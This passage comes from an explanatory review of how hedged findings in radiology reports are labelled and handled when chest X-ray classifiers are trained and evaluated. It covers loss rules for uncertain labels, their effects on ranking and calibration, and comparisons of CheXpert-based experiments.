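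A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements found several causes. In 101 examinations, the panel saw an enlarged heart but the report label was negative. Many intensive-care patients have repeated X-rays, and radiologists often do not mention the heart unless it has changed. In 65 examinations, the report label was positive for pleural effusion but the panel saw none. Radiologists who had access to earlier images would describe a "trace residual" effusion that was too faint for the panel to call from one examination. Some of the disagreement came from differences in the labelling instructions. For reports, the radiologist marked only the most specific finding, so an enlarged heart did not also count as an enlarged cardiomediastinum, but the panel marked both. This probably explains most of the 223 images that were positive for enlarged cardiomediastinum when the report label was negative.

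Standards for what is worth reporting also differ between countries. For *GreenRFM* (2026), Chinese radiologists re-examined 554 chest CT scans from a public dataset that were labelled positive for hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. By their local practice, only 188 (34%) showed a hernia worth reporting. The original labels were not necessarily wrong, since a small hernia can be visible without being important enough to report.

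A labeller meant to match the image can use clues from the rest of the report. Jain and colleagues found that an uncertain label for edema raised the odds that the panel would see a lung opacity by a factor of 7.9. This makes sense because a radiologist who writes "possible edema" has usually seen a pale area and is unsure what it is. A labeller that labels each finding separately does not use such links.

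The VisualCheXbert study first converted the CheXpert labeller's output to true and false by changing all the uncertain labels for each finding to whichever value worked better. This gave an average F1 of 0.54 against the panel's labels. A statistical model that predicted each finding from the labels for all 14 reached 0.65. The final system, VisualCheXbert, learned to predict from a report what an image classifier would output for the matching X-ray, and reached 0.68. But much of the gain came from enlarged cardiomediastinum, where F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.73, probably more because of the labelling instructions than because of hedges. For edema and pleural effusion, VisualCheXbert was not significantly better than the first conversion.

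A panel's reading of the images can also be wrong. The CheXpert panel had no patient histories or earlier images, and pneumonia is partly a clinical diagnosis. For appendicitis, the Bangkok researchers could compare CT reports with the patients' final diagnoses, but large chest X-ray datasets rarely have anything similar.

### Doubtful cases in the test set

To calculate an AUC, researchers need a yes or no label for every test image, so they have to decide how to handle the uncertain ones. Irvin and colleagues merged the CheXpert panels' four grades into two, counting "uncertain likely" as present and "uncertain unlikely" as absent, and then took a majority vote.

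The validation set's labels come from a majority vote of three radiologists, which discards their uncertainty. If two choose "uncertain likely" for an image and the third chooses "absent", the image is labelled positive, just as if all three had chosen "present". If one chooses "present" and the other two choose "uncertain unlikely", it is labelled negative. Ranking such an image wrongly therefore lowers a classifier's score as much as ranking an obvious case wrongly.

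Irvin and colleagues also compared the report labels with the panel's answers on the 500 test examinations. Some report labels were uncertain, but the panel answered only yes or no, so the researchers scored the labels twice, first changing every uncertain label to the panel's answer and then changing each one to the opposite.

An invented example shows how far apart the two scores can be. The panel finds edema in 8 of 20 patients. The labeller marks 6 reports true (5 of these patients have edema), 10 false (1 has edema) and 4 uncertain (2 have edema).

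| What happens to the 4 uncertain labels | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All changed to the panel's answer (best case) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 90% |
| All changed to the opposite (worst case) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 70% |
| All changed to true | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 80% |
| All changed to false | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 80% |
| Left out of the test | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 88% |

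No developer could achieve the best case in practice, because it requires knowing the panel's answers. But any rule for changing uncertain labels to true or false must give an accuracy between the best and worst cases. A wide gap between them means the result depends heavily on the uncertain labels.

Jain and colleagues applied the same method to the labels that a radiologist had assigned to the reports by hand. The F1 for atelectasis was 0.230 in the worst case and 0.595 in the best. The range was 0.453 to 0.581 for edema and only 0.422 to 0.463 for cardiomegaly. The average F1 over eight findings ranged from 0.470 to 0.561. How hedges are treated could therefore matter a great deal for atelectasis. But even perfect guesses about every hedge would leave the average at 0.561, so most of the mismatch between reports and images must have other causes.

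Irvin and colleagues compared the automated labels with their trained classifier on five findings. In the worst case, the labels did worse than the classifier on all five. In the best case, they did better only on atelectasis. A classifier can evidently match a panel's readings more closely than the kind of labels it learned from. One reason may be that the classifier and the panel both used only the image, while the radiologist who wrote the report knew more about the patient.

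Leaving doubtful cases out of the test makes a program look better, as the last row of the table suggests. Jo and colleagues scored their cancer classifier in three ways:

| Treatment of uncertain cases | Accuracy, recurrence | Accuracy, metastasis |
|---|---|---|
| Separate class | 97.3% | 95.0% |
| Merged with negative | 99.3% | 96.7% |
| Excluded | 100% | 99.0% |

For recurrence, an accuracy of 97.3% on 300 reports means eight errors. When reports with an uncertain label are excluded, accuracy on the remaining reports is 100%. Together, the published scores imply that the classifier had labelled all eight uncertain, while the physician judged two of them positive and six negative. But the exclusion removed a third of the sample, and the classifier gives no yes-or-no answer for those reports.

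The effect can be much larger. *GreenRFM* compared labels written by a language model with the official labels of Merlin, a collection of abdominal CT scans, which use a single code for both uncertain and missing values. When those values were excluded, kappa was 0.94 and precision 0.95. When they were counted as negative, kappa fell to 0.43 and precision to 0.33, although accuracy was still 0.91. Some of the fall must come from missing values rather than hedges, but the shared code makes it impossible to tell how much.

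## What can a training procedure do with an uncertain label?

Developers who train on uncertain labels have to choose how to count them, and they have not settled on a single rule. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) counts every uncertain CheXpert label as negative. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026) counts uncertain labels as positive in its main analysis and as negative in a separate analysis.

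Each rule amounts to a guess about how often a hedged finding is really present. Algebra shows what a classifier learns from each guess, and when a wrong guess makes it rank patients in the wrong order or only assign them the wrong probabilities.

### Binary cross-entropy

The loss introduced earlier, −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] for a target *y* and a predicted probability *p*, is called binary cross-entropy. It equals −log *p* when the finding is present and −log(1 − *p*) when it is absent, which in both cases is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigned to the right answer. A confident mistake therefore produces a very large loss. If the finding is present, a prediction of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a prediction of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

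For each finding, the network computes a raw score *z*, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A CheXpert classifier has 14 such outputs, and training minimises the sum of the losses over all findings and images.

The formula also works for targets between 0 and 1. With a target of 0.5, a prediction of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.92, and a prediction of 0.5 gives the lowest possible loss, 0.69. A developer can therefore give an uncertain label any target from 0 to 1.

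### The rules

The table gives the loss for a single uncertain label under each rule. The last column shows when the classifier would learn correct probabilities, assuming the definite labels are right.

| Rule | Loss for an uncertain label | Correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | none | hedged findings are present as often as definite ones in similar images |
| Uncertain-as-positive | −log *p* | every hedged finding is present |
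| Uncertain-as-negative | −log(1 − *p*) | every hedged finding is absent |
| Soft label *s* | −[*s* log *p* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*)] | a share *s* of hedged findings is present |
| Self-training | as for a soft label, with *s* from an earlier classifier | the same condition as for omission |
| Separate class | −log *p*ᵤ, where *p*ᵤ is the predicted probability of an uncertain label | depends on how the developer uses the three outputs |

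**Omission.** Irvin and colleagues write the loss for one image as

loss = −Σ 1[*y*ₖ ≠ u] · [*y*ₖ log *p*ₖ + (1 − *y*ₖ) log(1 − *p*ₖ)]

The sum runs over the 14 findings. The factor 1[*y*ₖ ≠ u] is 0 for an uncertain label and 1 for any other, which makes this a masked loss. If a radiologist hedges about consolidation but affirms a pleural effusion, the classifier still learns about the effusion from that image. However, findings with many hedges have a smaller training set.

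The **uncertain-as-positive** and **uncertain-as-negative** rules replace every uncertain label with 1 and 0 respectively. Both keep every image and need no change to the loss. Kreutzer and colleagues call the resulting classifiers "inclusive" and "exclusive". Irvin and colleagues warn that this replacement can distort what the classifier learns if an uncertain label carries information of its own.

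*More Than Positive and Negative* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also treats uncertain labels as positive, but reduces the penalty when the classifier assigns the finding a low probability. For predictions below 0.3, a straight line replaces the steep part of the −log *p* curve, so a prediction of 0.01 gives a loss of 2.2 instead of 4.6. The idea is that a hedged case that looks clearly negative may well be negative, so training should not push its probability up too hard.

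**Soft labels.** The simplest soft label is 0.5, which Barbano, Tartaglione and colleagues (2021), in *A Two-Step Explainable Approach for COVID-19 Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, describe as maximum uncertainty. Pham, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies*, instead replace each uncertain label with a random number, between 0.55 and 0.85 in one version and between 0 and 0.3 in another. They adapted this from label smoothing, which replaces targets of exactly 0 and 1 with less extreme ones to discourage overconfidence. They chose the ranges by experiment and acknowledge having no clear justification for them.

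Developers can also reduce the weight of an uncertain label. One of the rules tested for *GreenRFM* gives it a target of 0 but multiplies its loss by 0.3. In that study, uncertain and unmentioned findings share one code, which accounts for 92% of the hiatal hernia labels at one hospital. A target of 0 makes more sense for this mixture than for hedged findings alone, because radiologists usually don't mention a hernia when there isn't one.

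To apply self-training, Irvin and colleagues first train a classifier with the omission rule. They then run it on the training images, replace each uncertain label with the probability it predicts, and train again, leaving the definite labels unchanged. An older form of self-training accepts only predictions that pass a threshold and treats them as definite labels.

**Separate class.** The network has three outputs for each finding, *p*₁ for true, *p*₀ for false and *p*ᵤ for uncertain, which add up to 1. Irvin and colleagues hoped that the network would learn what an uncertain case looks like. A doctor wants the probability that the finding is present rather than the probability that a radiologist would hedge about it, so at prediction time Irvin and colleagues drop *p*ᵤ and rescale the other two, reporting *p*₁/(*p*₀ + *p*₁). For example, outputs of 0.4 for true, 0.1 for false and 0.5 for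 uncertain give a probability of 0.8.

Treating the labels as three separate classes loses their order, in which uncertain lies between absent and present. Another rule in *GreenRFM* keeps this order by training two yes-or-no outputs, one for "at least uncertain" and one for "present". An uncertain label counts as yes for the first output and no for the second.

### What a well-fitted classifier learns

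A classifier must give the same probability *p* to all training images it cannot distinguish, even if their reports differ. In a large group of such images, let *a* be the share labelled true, *b* the share labelled false and *u* the share labelled uncertain, so that *a* + *b* + *u* = 1. If the developer counts unmentioned findings as false, *b* includes the images whose reports don't mention the finding.

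Under the uncertain-as-positive rule, a share *a* + *u* of the images has the target 1, and a share *b* has the target 0. The average loss is

−[(*a* + *u*) log *p* + *b* log(1 − *p*)]

Its slope with respect to *p* is −(*a* + *u*)/*p* + *b*/(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* = *a* + *u*, so the classifier does best by predicting the average target. This holds for any mixture of targets because cross-entropy is a strictly proper loss, which means, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains, that only the true probability gives the best expected score. Here the true probability describes the labels, which may not match the patients' actual conditions.

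The other rules follow from the same calculation:

- Uncertain-as-negative teaches *a*.
- A soft label *s* teaches *a* + *su*. Random targets teach the same as their average, because the loss is a straight-line function of the target. The ranges that Pham and colleagues use therefore act like soft labels of 0.70 and 0.15.
- Omission teaches *a*/(*a* + *b*), the share of true labels among the definite ones.
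- A target of 0 with weight 0.3 teaches *a*/(*a* + *b* + 0.3*u*), which lies between omission and uncertain-as-negative.

Self-training looks more sophisticated than omission but leads to the same place. For these images, the first classifier predicts *a*/(*a* + *b*), which becomes the target for the uncertain ones. The second classifier then learns

*a* + *u* · *a*/(*a* + *b*) = *a*(*a* + *b* + *u*)/(*a* + *b*) = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

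The three outputs of the separate-class rule approach *a*, *b* and *u*, and dropping the uncertain output gives *a*/(*a* + *b*) again. A developer who kept all three outputs could instead report *a* + *su* for any chosen *s*, even after training. The ordered version also allows this, because its two outputs approach *a* + *u* and *a*.

The milder penalty of Peng, Yang and colleagues changes only low probabilities. Their full method applies it to both true and uncertain labels. An image group with *a* + *u* above 0.3 then gets the same probability as under uncertain-as-positive, a group with *a* + *u* = 0.25 gets 0.10, and a group with *a* + *u* below about 0.23 gets 0.

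The analysis so far describes an ideal classifier with unlimited data. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) notes that with small datasets, cross-entropy training falls far short of its theoretical guarantee. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) examines how much of that guarantee holds when the classifier can represent only some functions of the image, as real classifiers do. Omission, self-training and the separate-class rule could therefore give different results in practice. For example, the second round of self-training uses more images, and learning to recognise uncertain cases may improve the features that a network uses for the other two classes.

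### A case in which the order changes

Let *q* be the share of uncertain cases in which the finding is present. If the definite labels are right, the true probability of the finding in a group of similar images is *a* + *qu*. Treating uncertain cases as positive overestimates this probability by (1 − *q*)*u*, treating them as negative underestimates it by *qu*, and a soft label of *s* is exact when *s* = *q*.

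The table shows what a well-fitted classifier would predict for each of two invented appearances, A and B. For A, radiologists affirm the finding in 40% of reports, deny it in 10% and hedge in 50%. For B, they affirm it in 60%, deny it in 40% and never hedge.

| Rule | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain-as-negative | *a* | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Random targets from 0 to 0.3 | *a* + 0.15*u* | 0.48 | 0.60 |
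| Target 0 with weight 0.3 | *a*/(*a* + *b* + 0.3*u*) | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Soft label of 0.5 | *a* + 0.5*u* | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Random targets from 0.55 to 0.85 | *a* + 0.70*u* | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Omission, self-training or separate class | *a*/(*a* + *b*) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Uncertain-as-positive | *a* + *u* | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If half the hedged cases are positive (*q* = 0.5), the true probabilities are 0.65 for A and 0.60 for B, so patients with appearance A should rank higher. The uncertain-as-negative rule reverses this order, as do random targets between 0 and 0.3. The other rules get the order right, although most of them give A the wrong probability.

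If only a fifth of the hedged cases are positive (*q* = 0.2), the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.60, so B should rank higher. Uncertain-as-negative gets this order right, while uncertain-as-positive, omission and the soft label of 0.5 all reverse it. The true order changes at *q* = 0.4, close to the 36% in the Bangkok appendicitis study.

No rule is therefore safe for every finding. Leaving out the uncertain labels also makes an assumption about them, just as changing them to 1 or 0 does. For appearance A, it works like assuming that 80% of the hedged cases are positive.

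### When does AUC change?

A rule can affect AUC only by changing the order of the predictions. The choice of rule can change the order of A and B because B has more true labels than A and also more false ones. If one appearance has more true labels and fewer false labels than another, every rule in the table ranks it higher. This is also the true order if *q* is the same for both appearances. The rules can disagree about two appearances only when radiologists often hedge about one and usually commit themselves about the other.

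Even a reversal may hardly affect the AUC. Suppose a test set contains 100 patients with appearance A, 100 with appearance B and 800 with clear images and no disease. These 800 rank last under every rule. A pair of patients with equal scores counts as half, as in the definition in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026).

| Share of hedged cases that are positive | AUC with A and B in the right order | AUC with A and B reversed |
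|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.959 | 0.955 |
| 0.2 | 0.955 | 0.944 |

Ushio and colleagues also derive a formula for the best AUC that any classifier could reach given the true probabilities, which gives the same values as the middle column. Ranking two appearances in the wrong order lowers the AUC more when their true probabilities are further apart. Most of the pairs that make up the AUC compare a sick patient with one of the 800 clear cases, and every rule ranks those pairs correctly. A small difference in AUC can therefore hide a real change in the ranking of the doubtful patients, for whom a doctor is most likely to want help.

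In some circumstances the rules would not change the AUC. Suppose radiologists hedge in 30% of patients who have a finding and 10% of those who don't, whatever the image looks like. If the true probability for some appearance is *t*, a classifier learns a probability of 0.7*t* under uncertain-as-negative, 0.1 + 0.9*t* under uncertain-as-positive, and 0.7*t*/(0.7*t* + 0.9(1 − *t*)) under omission. All three increase with *t*, so the patients stay in the right order. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) proves the general result for labels that flip at a fixed rate in each class, and adds that such labels can still make learning harder when data are limited.

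But radiologists probably do not hedge at a fixed rate. In Bangkok they hedged mostly when the appendix was only slightly enlarged. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, analyse labels that are wrong more often for some images than for others. They show that such labels teach the probability

(1 − *r*₁)*t* + *r*₀(1 − *t*)

where *r*₁ is the share of positive cases with a wrong label and *r*₀ the share of negative ones, both for images of the same appearance. Training for the best AUC on these labels gives the best AUC for the true ones only if this expression keeps the appearances in their true order, and Menon and colleagues explain that in general it need not.

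They also prove that the order can stay the same when doubtful images have more wrong labels than clear ones. One of the conditions is that the error rate for positive cases must not rise relative to the rate for negative cases as the finding becomes more probable. The example above breaks this condition when *q* = 0.5. Under uncertain-as-negative, no positive cases with appearance B, which has a true probability of 0.60, are mislabelled, but 38% of those with appearance A, which has a true probability of 0.65, are (0.25 out of 0.65). This puts A below B.

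Appearances can also differ in *q*. Suppose two appearances both have 30% true, 30% false and 40% uncertain labels, but 20% of the first's uncertain cases are positive and 80% of the second's. Their true probabilities of being positive are 0.38 and 0.62, but every rule in the table gives them the same prediction. The developer would need more than a single uncertain label to separate them, such as a different target for each hedging phrase.

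### When do only the probabilities change?

If a rule changes patients' predicted probabilities but not their ranking, the AUC stays the same and the calibration changes. In the example with hedging rates of 30% and 10%, a patient with a true probability of 0.50 gets a predicted probability of 0.35 under uncertain-as-negative, 0.44 under omission and 0.55 under uncertain-as-positive.

A hospital that wants to flag every patient with at least a 50% chance of the finding would have to set the threshold at 0.35, 0.44 or 0.55, depending on the rule. With these thresholds, all three classifiers flag the same patients. With a threshold of 0.50 for all of them, the first two miss some of these patients and the third also flags some whose chance is below 50%. Measures that depend on a threshold, such as precision, recall and F1, would then differ between the rules, although AUC would not.

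Developers can often correct shifted probabilities after training. They usually use data held back from training to fit a simple function that converts the classifier's outputs into better probabilities (*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*). Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits any curve that never decreases. Ushio and colleagues use isotonic regression to recover approximate probabilities from soft labels distorted by an unknown change that preserves their order.

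Calibration needs held-back data with trustworthy labels, because calibrating against labels made by the same rule would reproduce the same shift. It also cannot correct a wrong ranking, since neither curve would normally reverse the order of two predictions. If a classifier gives A 0.40 and B 0.60 when A should rank higher, isotonic regression can at best make them equal.

### Why omission can be biased

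Irvin and colleagues compare the omission rule to deleting every incomplete record from a survey, and warn that it can produce a biased model unless the labels are missing completely at random. An image classifier needs a weaker condition. Under omission, it learns to predict *a*/(*a* + *b*), which equals the true probability when *q* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), meaning that among images that look alike, the finding is present equally often in hedged and definite cases. The two groups of images may still look different overall.

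Sportisse, Schmutz and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?* If doctors are less likely to label poor-quality images, the labels are "missing at random", meaning that the image's features explain which labels are missing. A classifier trained only on the labelled cases can then still learn the right probabilities, at least with enough data. If doctors prefer to label sick patients first, the missing labels depend on the diagnosis itself, and a classifier trained on the labelled cases will overestimate how common the disease is. They mention that labelled and unlabelled cases can also differ because doctors leave ambiguous diagnoses unlabelled.

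Hedging could satisfy the condition if a radiologist hedges only because the image is blurred, since the classifier receives the same image. But a radiologist may also use information that the classifier does not have, which could break the condition. Suppose two patients have the same pale patch on the X-ray, and only one has a fever. The radiologist writes "pneumonia" for the patient with the fever and "possible pneumonia" for the other. The omission rule keeps the first patient and drops the second, so the classifier learns to associate the patch with pneumonia too strongly.

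Self-training does not remove this bias, because the labels filled in by the first classifier carry it into the next round of training. *On Non-Random Missing Labels in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) describes this problem for methods that train a classifier on its own predictions.

Sportisse and colleagues propose a correction that gives more weight to labelled cases from classes that doctors often leave unlabelled. If only a third of the sick patients have a label, each labelled one counts three times. The method requires that the chance of a missing label depend only on the true class, so a faint pneumonia must be as likely to have a label as an obvious one. Hedging seems unlikely to meet that requirement. In the worked example with *q* = 0.5, 62% of the positive cases with appearance A have a definite label, compared with all of those with appearance B, so no single weight for positive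 cases would be right for both.

A more direct approach is to measure *q*. Radiologists could estimate it to within about 10 percentage points by establishing the true diagnosis, for example from follow-up scans, for 100 randomly chosen hedged cases of a finding. That would be enough to tell 0.2 from 0.5, but not to show whether *q* varies from one appearance to another.

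## Does the choice of rule change chest X-ray classifiers?

In theory, a rule for uncertain labels can make a classifier rank patients in the wrong order, make it give them the wrong probabilities, or have almost no effect. To find out which happens with real chest X-rays, researchers train the same network several times on the same images, changing only the rule, and compare the resulting classifiers.

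When AUC is averaged over several findings, classifiers trained under different rules usually score within 0.01 or 0.02 of one another. Gaps for single findings can be larger. The best-supported gap is for atelectasis, where counting hedged cases as present seems to help. These experiments treat every hedge about a finding alike, although labellers such as MAPLEZ can supply a percentage for each.

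### The CheXpert comparison

Irvin and colleagues compared five rules on their validation set of 200 examinations, which three radiologists had labelled from the images. They trained DenseNet-121, a common 121-layer image network, three times under each rule and kept the rest of the training procedure the same. For each rule, they took the ten best checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from each run and averaged the predictions of all 30.

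The table gives the AUC for the five findings they chose to compare. The means and gaps are calculated from their figures, and the last row repeats the shares of uncertain labels given earlier.

| Rule | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Consolidation | Edema | Pleural effusion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 | 0.889 |
| Uncertain-as-negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.889 |
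| Uncertain-as-positive | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.893 |
| Self-training | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.894 |
| Separate class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 | 0.895 |
| *Best minus worst* | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| *Uncertain, as a share of images with a mention* | 49% | 18% | 39% | 15% | 9% | |

No rule is best for every finding. Treating uncertain labels as positive is the best rule for atelectasis and the worst for consolidation, and these opposite results largely cancel out in the rule's mean score across findings.

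For each finding, Irvin and colleagues tested whether the best rule was significantly better than the worst. The difference was significant for atelectasis (0.858 with uncertain labels treated as positive, 0.811 as negative, p = 0.03) and cardiomegaly (0.854 with uncertain labels as a separate class, 0.828 with them omitted, p < 0.01), but not for the other three findings.

The last two rows of the table rank the findings in the same order, with the choice of rule mattering more when more of a finding's mentions are hedged. Five findings are too few to establish this pattern, but it makes sense, because a rule that changes few labels can't have much effect on the classifier.

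The results also fit the earlier algebra fairly well. An ideal classifier would learn the same probabilities from omission, self-training and the separate-class rule. The three rules score within 0.015 of one another for every finding except cardiomegaly, where the separate-class rule scores well above the other two. If that difference is real, it must come from how a network learns from limited data.

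### Why atelectasis and consolidation might differ

Irvin and colleagues think that a radiologist who writes "possible atelectasis" is usually naming the most likely finding rather than expressing doubt, and they suspect the same of "possible mild pulmonary edema". If so, most of these hedged findings are present, and counting them as positive adds mostly correct labels.

For consolidation, they point to a very common phrase, "findings may represent atelectasis versus consolidation", which their labeller marks as uncertain for both findings. When they checked the radiologists' readings of the images, many such cases had atelectasis and no consolidation. Counting both findings as positive in those cases would be right for atelectasis and wrong for consolidation. They give no counts, so we can't work out what share of the hedged cases was positive for either finding.

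This explanation fits the results for atelectasis better than those for consolidation. If consolidation is usually absent when a report hedges about it, uncertain-as-negative should be the best rule. Irvin and colleagues write that it is, but in their table it comes fourth of five, behind self-training, omission and the separate class. The top four are within 0.007 of one another, so the results suggest only that uncertain-as-positive, which comes last, is a poor choice.

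They attribute the cardiomegaly result to borderline hearts, which they say make up most of the uncertain cases and are described in phrases such as "minimal cardiac enlargement". If these cases are omitted, the classifier never learns from them, whereas a separate class makes it learn what they look like. Other hearts are labelled uncertain only because the radiologist called them "stable" or "unchanged", so changing the label to 1 or 0 is a guess. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require separating the borderline hearts from the stable ones, which their labeller does not do.

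### What 200 patients can show

The AUC of 0.858 for atelectasis has a 95% confidence interval of 0.806 to 0.910, which is roughly the range of values that different samples of 200 patients could have produced. This interval overlaps considerably with the one for uncertain-as-negative, 0.751 to 0.872. The difference between the two AUCs can still be significant because both classifiers scored the same patients. A few unusually hard cases would lower both AUCs, and Irvin and colleagues used a test that accounts for this.

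A more serious problem is that Irvin and colleagues chose which two rules to compare after seeing the scores. If all five rules were equally good, a rough calculation suggests that the highest- and lowest-scoring rules would still differ significantly in a one-sided test at the 5% level nearly half the time. They corrected for testing several findings, but not for picking the most extreme of the ten possible pairs. The atelectasis result is therefore weaker than p = 0.03 suggests, while the cardiomegaly result is more secure because its p-value is smaller.

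They also picked the checkpoints by their mean AUC on the same 200 examinations used for the comparison. This inflates every rule's AUC, and may inflate some more than others. The size of the effect depends on how many checkpoints they chose from, which is unclear. With 16 images per training step, their stated schedule would produce only about eight checkpoints per run, fewer than the ten they kept.

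Irvin and colleagues did not compare the rules on the 500-examination test set. They tested only one combined model, which used the best-performing rule for each finding: uncertain-as-positive for atelectasis and edema, the separate class for cardiomegaly and pleural effusion, and self-training for consolidation. Its AUC was 0.85 for atelectasis, 0.97 for pleural effusion and at least 0.90 for the others. For cardiomegaly, moving from the validation set to the test set, which had new patients and a larger panel of radiologists, raised the AUC by more than 0.04, more than any change of rule had.

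Detecting small differences would require a much larger test set. The interval for atelectasis extends about 0.05 either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 0.01 would require about 27 times as many patients, or some 5,400, though comparing two classifiers directly on the same patients could require fewer.

### Does the pattern repeat?

Pham and colleagues made a similar comparison on the same 200 examinations, testing three of the five rules and the random soft labels described earlier. They also used DenseNet-121, but with smaller images and only front views, and they did not average 30 checkpoints for each rule. These differences may explain why their scores are lower overall.

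| Rule | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Consolidation | Edema | Pleural effusion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 0.768 | 0.795 | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.925 | 0.863 |
| Uncertain-as-negative | 0.745 | 0.813 | 0.882 | 0.921 | 0.930 | 0.858 |
| Uncertain-as-positive | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.882 | 0.918 | 0.920 | 0.860 |
| Random targets from 0 to 0.3 | 0.781 | 0.815 | 0.920 | 0.923 | 0.918 | 0.871 |
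| Random targets from 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.818 | 0.834 | 0.874 | 0.925 | 0.921 | 0.874 |

The means for the first three rules differ by only 0.005. For comparison, Pham and colleagues raised the mean under omission from 0.857 to 0.863 just by cropping the images to the chest before training.

Atelectasis shows the same order as in the CheXpert comparison, with uncertain-as-positive first, omission second and uncertain-as-negative last. For consolidation, uncertain-as-positive was clearly behind uncertain-as-negative in that comparison, but here the two are tied at 0.882, well below omission.

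Pham and colleagues repeated each experiment with what they call conditional training. The network first learns to tell specific findings apart using only images in which the broader finding, such as lung opacity, is present. It then trains on all the images. This allows five comparisons of leaning positive with leaning negative. Each entry in the next table is the AUC when uncertain labels become 1, or a number nearer 1, minus the AUC when they become 0, or a number nearer 0.

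| Experiment | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Consolidation | Edema | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irvin and colleagues | +0.047 | −0.008 | −0.033 | +0.012 | +0.003 |
| Pham and colleagues, 1 or 0 | +0.055 | −0.033 | 0.000 | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| The same, with conditional training | +0.031 | −0.019 | −0.027 | 0.000 | −0.009 |
| Pham and colleagues, soft labels | +0.037 | +0.019 | −0.046 | +0.002 | +0.003 |
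| The same, with conditional training | +0.019 | +0.022 | +0.008 | −0.003 | +0.002 |

Leaning positive helps for atelectasis in all five versions. For consolidation, it hurts in three, makes no difference in one and helps slightly in another, so the effect may be real, but the evidence is mixed. For cardiomegaly, the direction depends on whether the labels are hard or soft, which is difficult to explain except as chance. The differences for edema and pleural effusion are small and vary in direction.

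These five rows are not independent, however, because they all rely on the same 200 patients and the same three radiologists. If several of these patients happened to have atelectasis that resembled the cases Stanford's radiologists hedge about, uncertain-as-positive would look good in every row. The repetition suggests that the atelectasis result is not an accident of one training run, but the result might not hold for other patients.

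Soft labels raised the mean AUC by 0.013 or 0.014 over the matching hard labels. Pham and colleagues regard this as a major improvement, but they report no confidence intervals or repeated runs for the comparison. The consolidation scores also look erratic. Changing the target from 0 to 1 made no difference, while changing it from 0 to an average of 0.15 raised the AUC by 0.038. If the rule alone caused these differences, they would probably be smoother.

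### Other networks on the same patients

The choice of network can matter more than the rule. Mitra, Chakravarty and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Search over Deep Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, trained seven kinds of network under three rules: omission, uncertain-as-negative and uncertain-as-positive. The networks started from random weights, from weights trained on ordinary photographs and then left fixed, or from those same weights with further training on X-rays. They tested all 63 combinations on the CheXpert validation images.

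The third way of starting worked best, giving every kind of network a mean AUC between 0.85 and 0.87 over nine findings. The rules could therefore differ only slightly in mean AUC. Mitra and colleagues report that uncertain-as-negative did well and that omission was the worst rule for most networks, but Pham and colleagues had found omission slightly better than either hard rule. Two networks trained with the same rule, uncertain-as-negative, scored 0.776 and 0.833 for atelectasis, a larger gap than the one between the best and worst rules in the CheXpert comparison.

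Mitra and colleagues' results also show how unreliable scores become when a finding has very few positive cases. Only one of the 234 test images had a lung lesion, and three of their best networks scored 0.305, 0.584 and 0.923 for it. They sensibly left such findings out of their averages. Fracture, for which hedges are rare anyway, had no positive images. Pneumonia, which has the largest share of hedges in CheXpert, had only eight, so this validation set provides very little evidence about the finding for which the rule might matter most.

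The choice of rule also mattered less than the choice of network in *High-Resolution Network with Dynamic Convolution and Coordinate Attention* (2023). The baseline network had a mean AUC of 0.875 with uncertain labels as negative and 0.879 with them as positive. A new design raised these to 0.904 and 0.913. Changing the network therefore raised mean AUC by 0.029 to 0.034, compared with 0.004 to 0.009 for changing the rule.

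Barbano and colleagues trained a classifier with uncertain labels set to a target of 0.5 and compared it with one trained under omission. They needed a reliable detector of ordinary chest findings as the first stage of a system for diagnosing COVID-19.

| Finding | Omission | Target of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Consolidation | 0.90 | 0.92 |
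| Edema | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Four findings improved and one got slightly worse, for an average gain of 0.014, reported without confidence intervals. The soft label may not explain the whole gain, because Barbano and colleagues also balanced the weight of positive and negative cases for each finding, and it is not clear that they did so for the omission classifier.

Agarwal and Sinha (2025), in *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images*, randomly changed each uncertain label to true or false. On average, this is the same as using a target of about 0.5, but with more noise. They wanted to find out how small an image can be before accuracy suffers, for clinics that can't afford powerful computers. Reducing the width from 224 to 197 pixels made no significant difference, but reducing it to 139 did.

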